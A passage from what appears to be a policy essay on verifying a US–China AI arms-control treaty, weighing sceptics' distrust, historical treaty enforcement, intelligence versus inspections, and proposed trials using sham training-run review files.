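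Under their proposal, the United States would deny China advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and skilled people, and develop its own AI as fast as possible. B would then depend on its spies to find out what A was training, and on its own strength to deter A from using it.

Dodge and Hochberg's distrust has some basis. Moscow broke several arms control agreements, and a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power has a strong motive to cheat. But some of their evidence supports a different conclusion. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and chose not to punish. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted, so the problem was a lack of will to enforce the treaty rather than a failure of verification. Dodge and Hochberg also cite the smuggling of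 restricted chips as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. If chips are that easy to smuggle, a policy of denying them to China would be hard to enforce too.

Spying can't easily replace inspections. Harack and colleagues note that a rival may improve its security at any time, so B can't count on the same access next year. An agreement also needs both sides to see enough, including the one with weaker intelligence services.

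The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines intelligence with inspections. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would give both everything it received, unfiltered. This would make it harder for the body to hide a breach. It would also give a rival's analysts the secrets from every inspection, which the neutral data centre is supposed to prevent.

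States have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, so hostility alone doesn't rule out an agreement. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to agree, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A treaty that looks hopeless today could therefore become possible suddenly, and the verification equipment would have to be ready.

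Scientists from rival states could start testing it before then. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty, and he thinks the work on AI will need to go much faster. Unofficial meetings have begun. More than 100 experts from universities, governments and AI companies met in California in April to discuss AI's nuclear and biological dangers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026).

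A useful trial would give inspectors a mixture of genuine and sham review files, with the sensitive passages protected. A second team, using the best available AI, would try to reconstruct the training methods from what the inspectors had seen. If the inspectors could reliably identify the shams within three weeks and the second team failed, the sceptics' claim that verification is almost impossible would be in serious doubt. The neutral data centre would need a similar trial, in which hackers from both governments tried to break into it.

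A successful trial would not answer the sceptics' political argument that a state in an AI race will refuse inspections however little they reveal. Only a real case could refute that. One state would have to let a rival inspect its review of a training run that mattered to it, and stop the run if the inspectors found that the review was a sham.
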